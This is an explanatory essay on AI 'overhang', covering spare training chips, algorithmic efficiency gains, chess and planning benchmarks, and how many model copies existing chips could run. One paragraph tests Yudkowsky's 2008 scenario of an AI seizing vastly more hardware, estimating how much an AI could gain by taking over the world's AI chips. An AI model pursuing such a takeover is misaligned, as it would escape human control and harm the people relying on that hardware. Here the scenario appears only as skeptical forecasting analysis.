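Stein-Perlman asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, developers in 2018 mainly lacked compute, or the willingness to pay for it. If it would have been much weaker, they also lacked the algorithms, and a bold investor would have wasted much of the money. Somebody might now say there was an overhang in 2018 in either case, but spending could have released it only in the first. Hindsight is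 still useful for forecasting, because how often researchers found large gains in the past is some evidence of how often they will do so again.

Finally, an ordinary delay between invention and use may not count as overhang. Second Thoughts compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because offices and homes already had computers, many of them connected to networks over existing telephone lines. But almost every new technology uses something that already exists, and over a long enough period almost any growth looks like the use of a stored reserve. The same essay says the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it grows about 35-fold in three years, so anyone who allows a three-year delay will find a 35-fold "overhang" even if developers use every chip as soon as they get it.

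One way to avoid this is to compare the overhang with the growth expected anyway over the same period. In the invented example, the usual growth rate would nearly double the largest run in six months. The laboratory's idle chips would therefore allow a run only about 1.5 times the size expected from the trend, which hardly needs a special term, while all its chips together would allow one about five times that expected size. Deciding whether a later advance was a jump requires a separate baseline.

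The chip industry before ChatGPT is a borderline case of overhang. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch their factories to new designs. AI developers have spent years drawing on this capacity and could never have used it all at once. But building a chip industry from nothing would have taken much longer, so the capacity was an overhang in a looser sense. The essay suggests that the spare capacity may run out over the next few years, since AI is likely to be using most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing by 2030.

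## Hardware overhang: chips that could support more than they do

"Spare hardware" can mean chips that a developer already owns or rents but uses for other work, such as answering customers' questions instead of training a new model. It can also mean chips that other companies could rent or sell to the developer, or new chips that the developer could buy with enough money and time, including some that nobody has made yet. AI Impacts defines hardware overhang in terms of hardware that owners could divert to powerful AI once the software exists, which covers only chips that somebody already has.

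Researchers often count all of these in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

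This unit leaves out memory and networking, although a chip can calculate only as fast as it receives numbers from its memory and from the other chips working on the same model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the example of the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. They assume that training on H800s mostly achieves only 15–35% of the peak. Two stocks of chips that are equal in this unit may therefore differ a good deal in what they can train.

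### Chips that a developer uses for other work

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). With one million, a lab could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. In 2025, however, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development.

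Only a small part of research and development compute goes into the final training of released models. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, and at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public. The rest pays for experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never release.

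If OpenAI's share was the same in 2025, its final training runs took about 5% of all its compute. A single three-month run that uses 5% of a year's compute occupies 20% of the chips while it lasts, so stopping everything else to give it all the chips would make it only five times larger, not 20. But experiments involve waiting, failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar moved from experiments to a final run would probably buy more calculation.

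Managers can reassign these chips immediately, but the chips may be too far apart to train one model efficiently. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the same weights, and slow connections leave them waiting. The largest site that Epoch AI lists for OpenAI at the end of 2025, a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta, had about 370,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's total, or less if Microsoft kept some for itself. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to spread the training over several. Managers can more easily switch the chips to running copies of a finished model, because the copies can work separately.

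### Chips that other companies own

Any single developer's chips are a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 12 to 16 million of them were running. The five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

Most of the remaining chips are already used for other purposes. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram, and about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Smaller developers, biologists and makers of video generators use some of the rest. A developer that wants these chips has to offer their owners more than they earn from the present use.

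It also has to deal with a few very large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some compete with the developers who rent from them.

Still, a single contract can transfer the use of many chips. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its rival xAI's data centre in Memphis. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Together with part of a second xAI site, it will cost up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

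Large deals like this one leave less compute for other customers. Epoch AI reports that hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 and considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. If the two companies have a fifth of the world's AI compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% of it within five years. A reserve that looks very large today could therefore shrink quickly.

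### Chips that money could buy

The number of new chips a developer could get depends mostly on how long it can wait. The table combines the waits given earlier for rented chips and new factories with more recent figures for installation and construction.

| What the developer does | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Moves its own chips to other work | Little beyond the decision itself |
| Rents up to a few thousand chips | About zero |
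| Rents a whole data centre | As long as the negotiations take |
| Installs chips that a manufacturer has delivered | Weeks to three months |
| Builds a large data centre on empty land | Up to two years |
| Waits for a new chip factory | Four to five years |

A training run then takes further weeks or months.

The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it triples again in a year, there will be two new chips for every one that existed at the start. New chips are therefore the largest of the three stocks for a developer with a year or more to prepare. A developer that has to act this week can count on little except the chips it already controls. Many chips are also idle during the short wait for installation. Of the chips sold by the end of 2025, the equivalent of 4 to 8 million H100s were probably not running yet, which is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used together. These chips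 were hardly spare, though, since their buyers had already paid for them and planned to use them.

A new data centre also needs buildings, cooling and electricity. A site that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. By November 2026 only Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Memory may be another bottleneck. It made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, so getting many more chips also depends on the companies that make memory.

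### How spare hardware builds up

Spare hardware can only build up if people buy chips for purposes other than AI. For decades, they bought them for games, office work and scientific simulations. Sandberg argued that the longer AI software lags behind, the more of this hardware will be available to run it.

Software may lag behind hardware because AI researchers can't get access to large machines. A reader of *Are we in an AI overhang?* credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with foreseeing this. Moravec assumed researchers would not get supercomputers until AI had proved itself, so the field would have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough computing power for about $1,000. The reader thought AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in neural networks in 2012, had proved him right. Another reader said chip designers had spent years "banking" advances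 in parallel computing that had no good use until neural networks came along.

Companies now buy the chips best suited to AI and start using them within weeks or months of delivery. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. There is also little sign of idle capacity. In May 2026, demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, according to a newsletter summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If AI software stopped improving, buyers would presumably order fewer chips, so a large surplus would be unlikely to build up unnoticed for a decade.

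This makes it harder for an AI to spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, as Yudkowsky described in 2008. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, an AI would have had to start on about 3,200 of them to expand that much. If it had started on the largest single site, with about 470,000, taking over every other AI chip in the world would have given it only about 34 times as much hardware. It could also have tried ordinary computers, but most lack the memory and fast connections that large models need.

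Today's hardware is in one respect easier to convert than the hardware of 2008. It already has suitable memory, networks and power, and its operators know how to run large models, so a developer with a better program might need only to replace the software. But the chips are already being used to earn money or run experiments, and someone would have to give up that use.

A collapse in investment could bring back a hardware overhang. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, but sees no guarantee that this rapid growth in spending will continue. If revenue fell short of investors' expectations, companies might be left with millions of chips and too few customers. Researchers who made a discovery a few years later could rent those chips cheaply, though the chips would be old.

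### Jones's forecast and what happened

Spending on hardware can rise quickly when companies have the money but have not yet decided to spend it. In July 2020, for example, Jones expected Google, Facebook and similar companies to follow the $5 million GPT-3 with projects a hundred times larger within months.

Jones also thought that compute could become much cheaper. His $5 million figure was based on about $1,000 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Going by its price and advertised speed, a gaming card could do the same work for $25. He strongly suspected that other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching that price, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. One possible bottleneck was networking, because linking 500,000 chips is very different from linking 500, and testing new methods might take longer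 than a few months.

Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced a training run with close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that his post now seemed "shrill" to him. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely. He had treated his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical, but he was the only person he knew who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it. He still believed budgets could be far larger, but persuading the people who controlled them was "apparently much harder than I thought".

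The hundredfold increase came in March 2023 with GPT-4, from OpenAI rather than one of the large companies Jones had named. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had until then increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3. Jones had cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for the compute of the largest training runs before 2020, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would have taken 23 months.

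The overhang Jones described was real, but developers used it up more slowly than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. He had noted that most of that trend came from rising investment, so companies had already been drawing on their unspent money for years. GPT-3 did not make them spend it faster.

Jones was more accurate about how much compute the money would buy. At his price of $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, $1 billion would pay for a run of about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025, five years after his post. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 that year cost around $500 million, half of Jones's $1 billion.

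The budgets of the large companies grew much more slowly than the cost of a single training run. Jones put capital spending at about $20 billion a year each for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion, according to Quartz (2026), or about $100 billion each, five times Jones's figure. The compute cost of a very large training run rose about a hundredfold, from $5 million for GPT-3 to $500 million for Grok 4. The leading AI developers' own compute budgets have recently grown faster than the large companies' capital spending. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

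A $500 million training run is about 0.1% of what those four companies invested in 2025, whereas Jones had thought 1% of his three companies' spending plausible. By that standard, companies could still fund a much larger run. But the companies he was writing about had plenty of money left over. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by the five largest cloud and data centre companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can still borrow, and a later Epoch AI analysis of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Even so, comparing training costs with corporate budgets gives much weaker evidence of unused potential than it did in 2020.

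### The larger run that OpenAI did not make

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If OpenAI had kept to its old pattern, the model would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for the main stage of its training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, though the exact figures are uncertain.

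The likely reason is that developers gained more by using compute in another way. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made extra post-training far more useful. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute to a tenth and get the same performance. In its example, pre-training a model would cost $20 million instead of $200 million, while post-training would still cost $2 million.

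OpenAI could have tried to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required post-training data that the company may not have had, and many more experiments, each slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Epoch AI therefore thinks that OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one.

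OpenAI kept its chips in use even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI clearly had a hardware overhang in training compute, because it had already completed a larger run and had since gained more chips. But it may have had almost no overhang in capability, because if Epoch AI's explanation is correct, moving chips from experiments to a larger final run would have delayed OpenAI's model and quite possibly made it worse. Jones, by contrast, thought the companies in his forecast could build much better models as soon as their executives saw the value of doing so.

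Calling the skipped run an overhang without naming the measure therefore seems misleading. But ignoring the skipped run would also be a mistake, because the best use of the chips can change quickly. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million of post-training in Epoch AI's illustration would grow to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the original pre-training, and post-training would no longer be a cheap substitute for a larger run. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use the new methods at scale, so it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

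## Algorithmic overhang: methods that would get more from the same hardware

The reasoning methods that made a smaller GPT-5 worthwhile also released an algorithmic overhang, because they got more out of chips that developers already had. An algorithmic overhang can come from methods that nobody has discovered yet, as these once were, or from public methods that developers have not adopted. The balance between model size and training data was first the one kind and then the other. From 2020 to 2022, developers who followed the published advice trained models that were too large on too little data. They could have used a better balance on the same chips, but nobody had worked it out. After the correction appeared in 2022, developers who kept to the old balance were neglecting a known method.

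A developer can test a published method, estimate its gain and use the method in the next training run. Developers can only guess the gain from undiscovered methods, based on how much researchers have found before. Many methods fall between these two groups because one laboratory has them and keeps them secret.

### One gap with two names

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) defines hardware overhang as having enough compute but poor algorithms, which describes algorithmic overhang equally well. For a single task on a single machine, the two terms often describe the same gap. The 1988 computer, for example, was far more powerful than production planning required, and the planning programs of the time were far worse than they could have been.

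Hardware overhang and algorithmic overhang can occur separately when something other than the method is holding developers back. The companies Jones wrote about in 2020 had a working method and the money for larger models, so they had a hardware overhang whether or not anyone improved the method. A laboratory that uses every chip around the clock has no idle hardware, but a better training method would still get more out of its chips.

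A better method may also be a poor fit for the hardware that exists. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as a conventional program to play equally well on a 1990s processor. Hippke added that some old machines might not be able to run such a network at all. A reader replied that they could, very slowly, by loading one layer at a time. If AGI needs a kind of chip that is still rare, older chips will add little to the overhang, and it will stay small until factories have made more of the kind AGI needs.

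### Champion-level chess on an old computer

Chess gives the clearest measurement of an algorithmic overhang, because its Elo ratings cover people and programs from every period. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 purpose-built chess chips. Hippke asked when an ordinary home computer running a modern program could first have played that well.

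The program was Stockfish 8, a 2016 version that does not use a neural network. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions it could examine, and had it play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. This gave a rating for each speed, and Hippke used old benchmark results to match the speeds to real processors. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 processor sold in 1994 ran about 70 million, so a home computer running it could have played at champion level three years before Deep Blue did.

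In the follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used direct counts of the positions Stockfish examines per second on various processors. This moved the date to 1997, whereas the programs people actually had on their home computers reached that level in about 2006. Hippke still put the overhang at about ten years at most.

The year is uncertain. According to the follow-up, a Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move. Hippke's ratings give Stockfish almost 2,980 points at that speed, over 100 more than Kasparov, which would put the date at 1995 or earlier. Hippke warned that matching speeds to years could be off by a factor of a few, so a range of 1994 to 1997 seems fair.

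Some of the other weaknesses are small. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no 486 had, but thought this changed the result by less than a year. In the other direction, nobody had rewritten the program for old processors, and doing so might have made it a few times faster.

A much bigger problem is that Stockfish's programmers had modern computers. They test changes to the code by having the program play thousands of fast games. A good desktop processor of 2021 examines about 11,500 times as many positions per second as the 1995 Pentium, so the Pentium would have needed about 32 years to do one day of the newer processor's testing. A programmer in 1995 could have run Stockfish if given a copy, but could hardly have developed it. Paul Christiano raised this problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted experimenters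 to leave out any chess knowledge that had taken more compute to produce than earlier programmers had available, because including it could make human research look much more productive than it was.

The problem is worse for neural networks. One of Christiano's readers gave the example of KataGo, a program for the board game Go. It beats older programs running on large clusters, even when it uses a single processor core and searches ahead very little. But nobody could plausibly have trained its network on hardware from 20 years earlier.

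Christiano also pointed out that new programs are partly better and partly just better suited to big computers. To separate the two effects, he proposed running new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. Hippke tried the second test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so the test couldn't show how far behind it was. Hippke also compared two versions of Stockfish and found that the 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while good home computers had become only about eight times faster. He credited algorithms with 50–70% of the gain in rating, though all the games were fast.

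Hardware looks more important when the goal is to match an older level of play. A later comparison used Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship. With modern software, a team could have won that title on about a fiftieth of the compute, but modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. Software matters more at today's level of play, because the old programs can hardly reach that level on any computer.

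Hippke concluded that future algorithms would probably get 100 to 1,000 times more out of today's hardware, but the experiments do not really support this. A reader of *Measuring hardware overhang* objected that the experiments showed chess had an overhang when IBM built Deep Blue, not that it has one now. Programmers may since have found most of the possible improvements. The same reader pointed out that adding whole numbers never had an overhang, because the obvious method is nearly the best possible.

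### The planning benchmark

Software produced a much larger gain in the production-planning example than in chess. The figures, including the 43,000-fold gain from better algorithms, match those in the original 2010 report to the US President. The example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, who also cited a 30,000-fold gain from algorithms on a related class of problems between 1991 and 2008.

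Both of his examples come from numerical optimisation, where programs all look for the same answer and differ only in how long they take. The report warns that progress is harder to measure in speech recognition, translation and chess, where much of the improvement is in quality. The planning case is also unlikely to be typical, because the report uses it to illustrate a claim that algorithms have often improved more than processors. A forecast for AI based on that case would predict about 860 times as much gain from better software as one based on the Fritz comparison, which covers a slightly longer period. For another standard problem, finding values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, researchers who compared programs and machines about 20 years apart credited hardware and software almost equally.

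### How fast language models become more efficient

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier result falls. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported that the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain from hardware over the same period. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the estimated pace could change about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or hard. Older methods can reach an easy target with some extra compute, so newer methods appear to have added little.

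Estimates for language models differ even more. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier leading model with less compute. It found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, but described the method as quite unreliable because there were so few cases. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, used a similar approach. For each level of capability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less compute than any before, and fits a line through them. The median slope is 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The author's own forecast for the following year was more cautious, at 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

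| Estimate | Period and scope | Yearly reduction in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023, pre-training | About 3 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023, pre-training | About 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparisons | Models that matched earlier leaders | 2 to 400 times, median about 10 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |
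| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | The author's best guess, including post-training | About 10 times, probably 2 to 50 |

Because these gains compound, a threefold yearly gain cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 9 over two years, while a 60-fold yearly gain cuts it by a factor of 3,600.

The estimates disagree partly because the higher ones cover recent years and include post-training, and partly because they are noisy. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend line is fitted to only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one that implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Newer models may also have had more training on the kinds of questions in the benchmarks. Many of them reason at length before answering, which reduces training compute but uses more inference compute, which the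 estimates don't count.

More elaborate statistical methods also have problems. The 2024 estimate of threefold progress assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. One of its authors now calls this clearly false, and accepts a critic's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capability with only 3% of the training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the method required a trained BERT. Like the modern chess program, DistilBERT depends on computation done earlier on larger machines. Estimates of this kind are therefore better evidence of how little compute others need to copy an existing capability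 than of what the first developer could have done with less hardware.

"Several times a year" seems a reasonable summary of this evidence, and anything more precise is mostly guesswork.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small language models with and without various improvements to find out whether methods help large training runs more than small ones. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Their benefits also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, rather than the 21.7-fold gain that multiplying the individual gains would suggest.

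The exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network for handling text, to the Transformer, the type behind GPT-3 and its successors. At an easy target, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a harder one 29 times less. This happens when the error falls faster with compute under the new method. Suppose that the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−a under the old method and C^−b under the new one, where C is compute and b is larger than a. The gain is then

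*f(C) = f(C₀) × (C / C₀)^p, with p = 1 − a/b*

where C₀ is some reference amount of compute. For example, if p is 0.3, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that gives an eightfold gain at 10^16 FLOP would then give a gain of about 500 at 10^22 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold.

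This greatly lowers the estimate of what the hardware of the early 2010s could have done. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, a trend that puts them at roughly 10^16 FLOP in 2013. A developer in 2013 with all the methods of 2023 would have gained the equivalent of about two years of growth in compute, rather than the nearly six implied by the 3,360-fold figure.

The numbers are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. Researchers also know much less about tuning large LSTMs than about tuning large Transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the trend implies.

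If the pattern holds, some past "algorithmic progress" was due to growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of Transformers that share the same improved design but use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary Transformer stays constant at a factor of two. If training runs stopped growing, the gains relative to the LSTM would stop too, even if researchers kept working.

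Scale-dependence may make the overhang bigger for a laboratory that has a very large cluster today. A method that looks mediocre in a small test could greatly improve a full training run, and researchers might discard it without trying it at that scale.

### Whether researchers can find new methods without more hardware

If discovering a method takes more chips than developers have, they can't use the overhang until they get enough. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and, separately, the speed of the hardware that ran them.

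Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no calculation because they only made existing operations more efficient, although some of these required many chips for a short test. Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had never had more than eight H100s, or more compute than was used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

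His totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished work and later tests at larger scale. Developers spend far more on these than on the experiments that end up in a paper. His count also gives every innovation the same weight, although a couple of them may have produced most of the gains. A team at the University of Chicago is less optimistic in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. In their review, the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

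The Transformer fits both accounts. Inventing it took little compute, but much of its advantage appears only at scales its inventors did not test. A small group could therefore find the next such method using a few chips without learning how much it helps at larger scales.

Finding better methods also takes more computation over time. Barnett found that the computation needed for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, among innovations where it could be measured. At that rate, the typical innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That is far beyond most universities, but OpenAI had about 1,700 times as many chips at the end of 2025. Even if the supply of new chips stopped, the largest laboratories could keep looking for better methods for years, though they would have to choose more carefully which to test at full scale.

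## Inference overhang: more computation to run a model than is being spent

An inference overhang is spare computation for running a trained model. A developer could use it to run many copies at once, each on its own task, or to let one copy work longer on a hard problem. Both uses draw on the same chips, so a developer that uses a hundred times as much computation on each problem can work on only a hundredth as many.

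### How many copies the training chips could run

A rough estimate needs only the amount of training data and the length of the training run. Let D be the number of training tokens and N the number of active parameters, meaning the weights that the model uses for each token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the cost of passing one token through a network at about 2N FLOP. In training, the computer must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each weight, which costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6N per token, and running the finished model about 2N:

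*training compute ≈ 6ND*

*output tokens that the same compute would pay for ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D*

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to run and to train on the same data.

Suppose that D is 15 trillion tokens and that training took 100 days. In another 100 days, the same chips could produce 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. If one worker produces 10 tokens a second, that equals the output of about 520,000 workers.

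*Counting AGIs*, a forum post on the likely number of early AGIs, reconstructs a similar estimate for GPT-4 by the forecaster Tom Davidson. He assumed about 500 billion parameters, 20 training tokens per parameter and a 115-day training run, which gave 300,000 copies. He expected GPT-5 to allow 3 million copies and GPT-6 30 million, because he assumed each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data. By the formula above, only the extra data increases the number of copies. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, since OpenAI trained it with much less compute than the old trend implied.

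The figure of 10 tokens a second is a loose convention. *Counting AGIs* lists alternatives from 1.16, the average typing speed, to 13.3, which is Davidson's rate converted from words to tokens. The same chips give 4.5 million workers at the lowest rate and 390,000 at the highest.

### Why the real number is smaller

The first estimate assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. In training, they can process many tokens of a text at once, because the whole text already exists. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to read its weights from memory at every step. Operators serve many users with each read, but each user then waits longer. Fast answers also require many chips to work on one token, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* identifies the delay in passing data between them as a critical bottleneck. If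 the chips are one-fifth as efficient as in training, the 520,000 workers become about 100,000.

Memory is a particular problem for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because they keep returning to the same instructions, files and earlier steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text that the model has already processed. The chips have to keep the results of that processing in memory so that they don't repeat the full calculation. Agents' total token count therefore greatly overstates how much new computation they require.

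The estimate also has to be corrected for the number of tokens a model needs to do useful work. A model may write pages of reasoning, follow a wrong idea and start again where a person would need a few sentences. If it needs ten times as many tokens for the same work, the estimate falls from 100,000 workers to 10,000. *Counting AGIs* considers multipliers of up to 10,000, and at that upper limit the whole cluster would replace about ten people.

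| Illustrative assumption | Workers the training chips could run |
|---|---|
| Chips as efficient as in training, 10 tokens a second per worker | 520,000 |
| Chips one-fifth as efficient | About 100,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens for the same work | About 10,000 |

These copies can work around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so 10,000 copies would work as many hours as 42,000 people with 40-hour weeks.

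Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, complicates the calculation because it involves a lot of inference. The model writes many attempts at a problem, and the developer's software rewards the successful ones. Each token takes about 2N operations to write and another 6N to train on, for a total of 8N. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, cites a chart from xAI suggesting that by July 2025 the company was using as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. With that split, total training compute is 12ND, which is enough to generate 6D tokens of output instead of 3D.

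That allows more copies only if the developer adds chips, rather than using the same ones for longer. To finish both stages in 100 days, it would need about three times as many chips, because they do the writing part of reinforcement learning at the lower efficiency of inference. It could then run about 310,000 copies instead of 100,000. But reinforcement learning also teaches models to write much more before they answer, about 30 times more in one of Ord's examples. If every task took 30 times as many tokens, the number of workers would be back to about 10,000.

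### Whether the capacity is unspent

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye 2026, published by Epoch AI) estimates how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027, given the supply of fast memory. The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents for the most capable models and about 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Working nonstop, 33 to 171 million agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye count only hours and note that the quality of the work varies.

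This capacity is an overhang only if nobody is using it. Li and Bye calculate that using 20% of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold annually, it will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. So there could be far more agents than customers have work for. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* projects a shortage soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts.

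Both forecasts could be correct for different years, and the predicted surplus depends heavily on prices. If prices fell by a factor of five, the same agents would bring in about $0.5 to $1 trillion, which fits the expected revenue. Customers would still have to find work for all the agents.

Capacity for running agents is also growing faster than ordinary chip counts suggest. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes mainly from Nvidia's newer chips, which have more and faster memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the estimate, adds that one of these chips delivered only about half the predicted output when Epoch AI tested it on a real model. Estimates of the number of possible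 agents could easily be wrong by a similar factor.

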